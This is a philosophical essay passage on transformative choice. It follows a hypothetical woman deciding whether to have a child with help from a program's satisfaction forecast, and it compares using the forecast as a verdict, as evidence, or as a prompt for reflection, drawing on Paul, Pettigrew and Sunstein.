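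If a program steered Ana's choice, her later approval couldn't show that it had been right to do so. People sometimes judge a nudge, a design that steers choices without forbidding any, by whether the person it steered later approves. Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, that this test fails when the nudge leads to a transformative experience, since the person may approve only because the experience changed her values. He tries to replace the test with his method of weighting selves, which would also count her earlier values.

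### Three ways for Ana to use a forecast

Suppose Ana's program predicts a 54 percent chance that she will be slightly less satisfied with her life if she becomes a mother. She could let the forecast decide and stay childless, weigh it against other evidence, or use it as a prompt to ask what kind of person she wants to become.

| Objection | Verdict | Piece of evidence | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
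| Later gladness may only reflect attachment | Not met | Met if she discounts it | Met, because she doesn't rely on it |
| Nothing fixes the weight of her later values | Not met, because the program sets the weight | Partly met, because she sets it | Partly met, because she judges the values themselves |
| The choice isn't her own | Not met | Mostly met, though not by Paul's standard | Met as far as it can be |
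| Commitment and aspiration have no role | Not met | Leaves room for both | Gives her something to aspire to or reject |
| She only appears to choose | Not met | Depends on what the program leaves out | Depends on who writes the questions |

A person can reasonably accept a program's verdict when little depends on the choice. For example, Ana could let a website choose her books if it reliably picks ones she enjoys more than those she picks herself. But if a program tells her only whether to have a child, she can't see how close the forecast is or how much weight the program has given to values she doesn't yet have.

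The 54 percent is so close to even that, as evidence, it should move Ana only slightly. She can set it beside her sister's account of what Leo has added to her life and taken from it, her colleague's account of life without children, and her own wishes. She can also test whether the weight she gives her present values changes the answer. If having a child comes out ahead whether that weight is half or three quarters, she needn't settle on an exact figure. If the answer changes, her decision depends on how far she is willing to be guided by her predicted future self. Choosing this way gives her control, which may be all that Bloom thinks people want, but it won't satisfy Paul.

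When Ana uses the forecast as a prompt for reflection, the changes behind it matter more than the forecast itself. If mothers like her say they stopped caring much about promotion, she can ask whether she would welcome becoming someone like that or whether the idea appals her. She can also act on the answer before she decides, perhaps by looking after Leo for several weekends or agreeing with her partner who would get up at night and whose hours would change. She should ask the same questions about the woman she would become without children, since a program that prompted her to consider only motherhood could steer her by making one life seem strange and the other normal.

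If she uses a forecast only as a prompt, she can always find an answer that suits what she already wants. If the program had good evidence of a 90 percent chance that she would be much less satisfied, reflecting on her ideals wouldn't be enough. She would need a reason to think she was an exception, or something she cared about enough to accept the loss. At 54 percent she needs neither, and her answers to the questions can reasonably count for more than the forecast.
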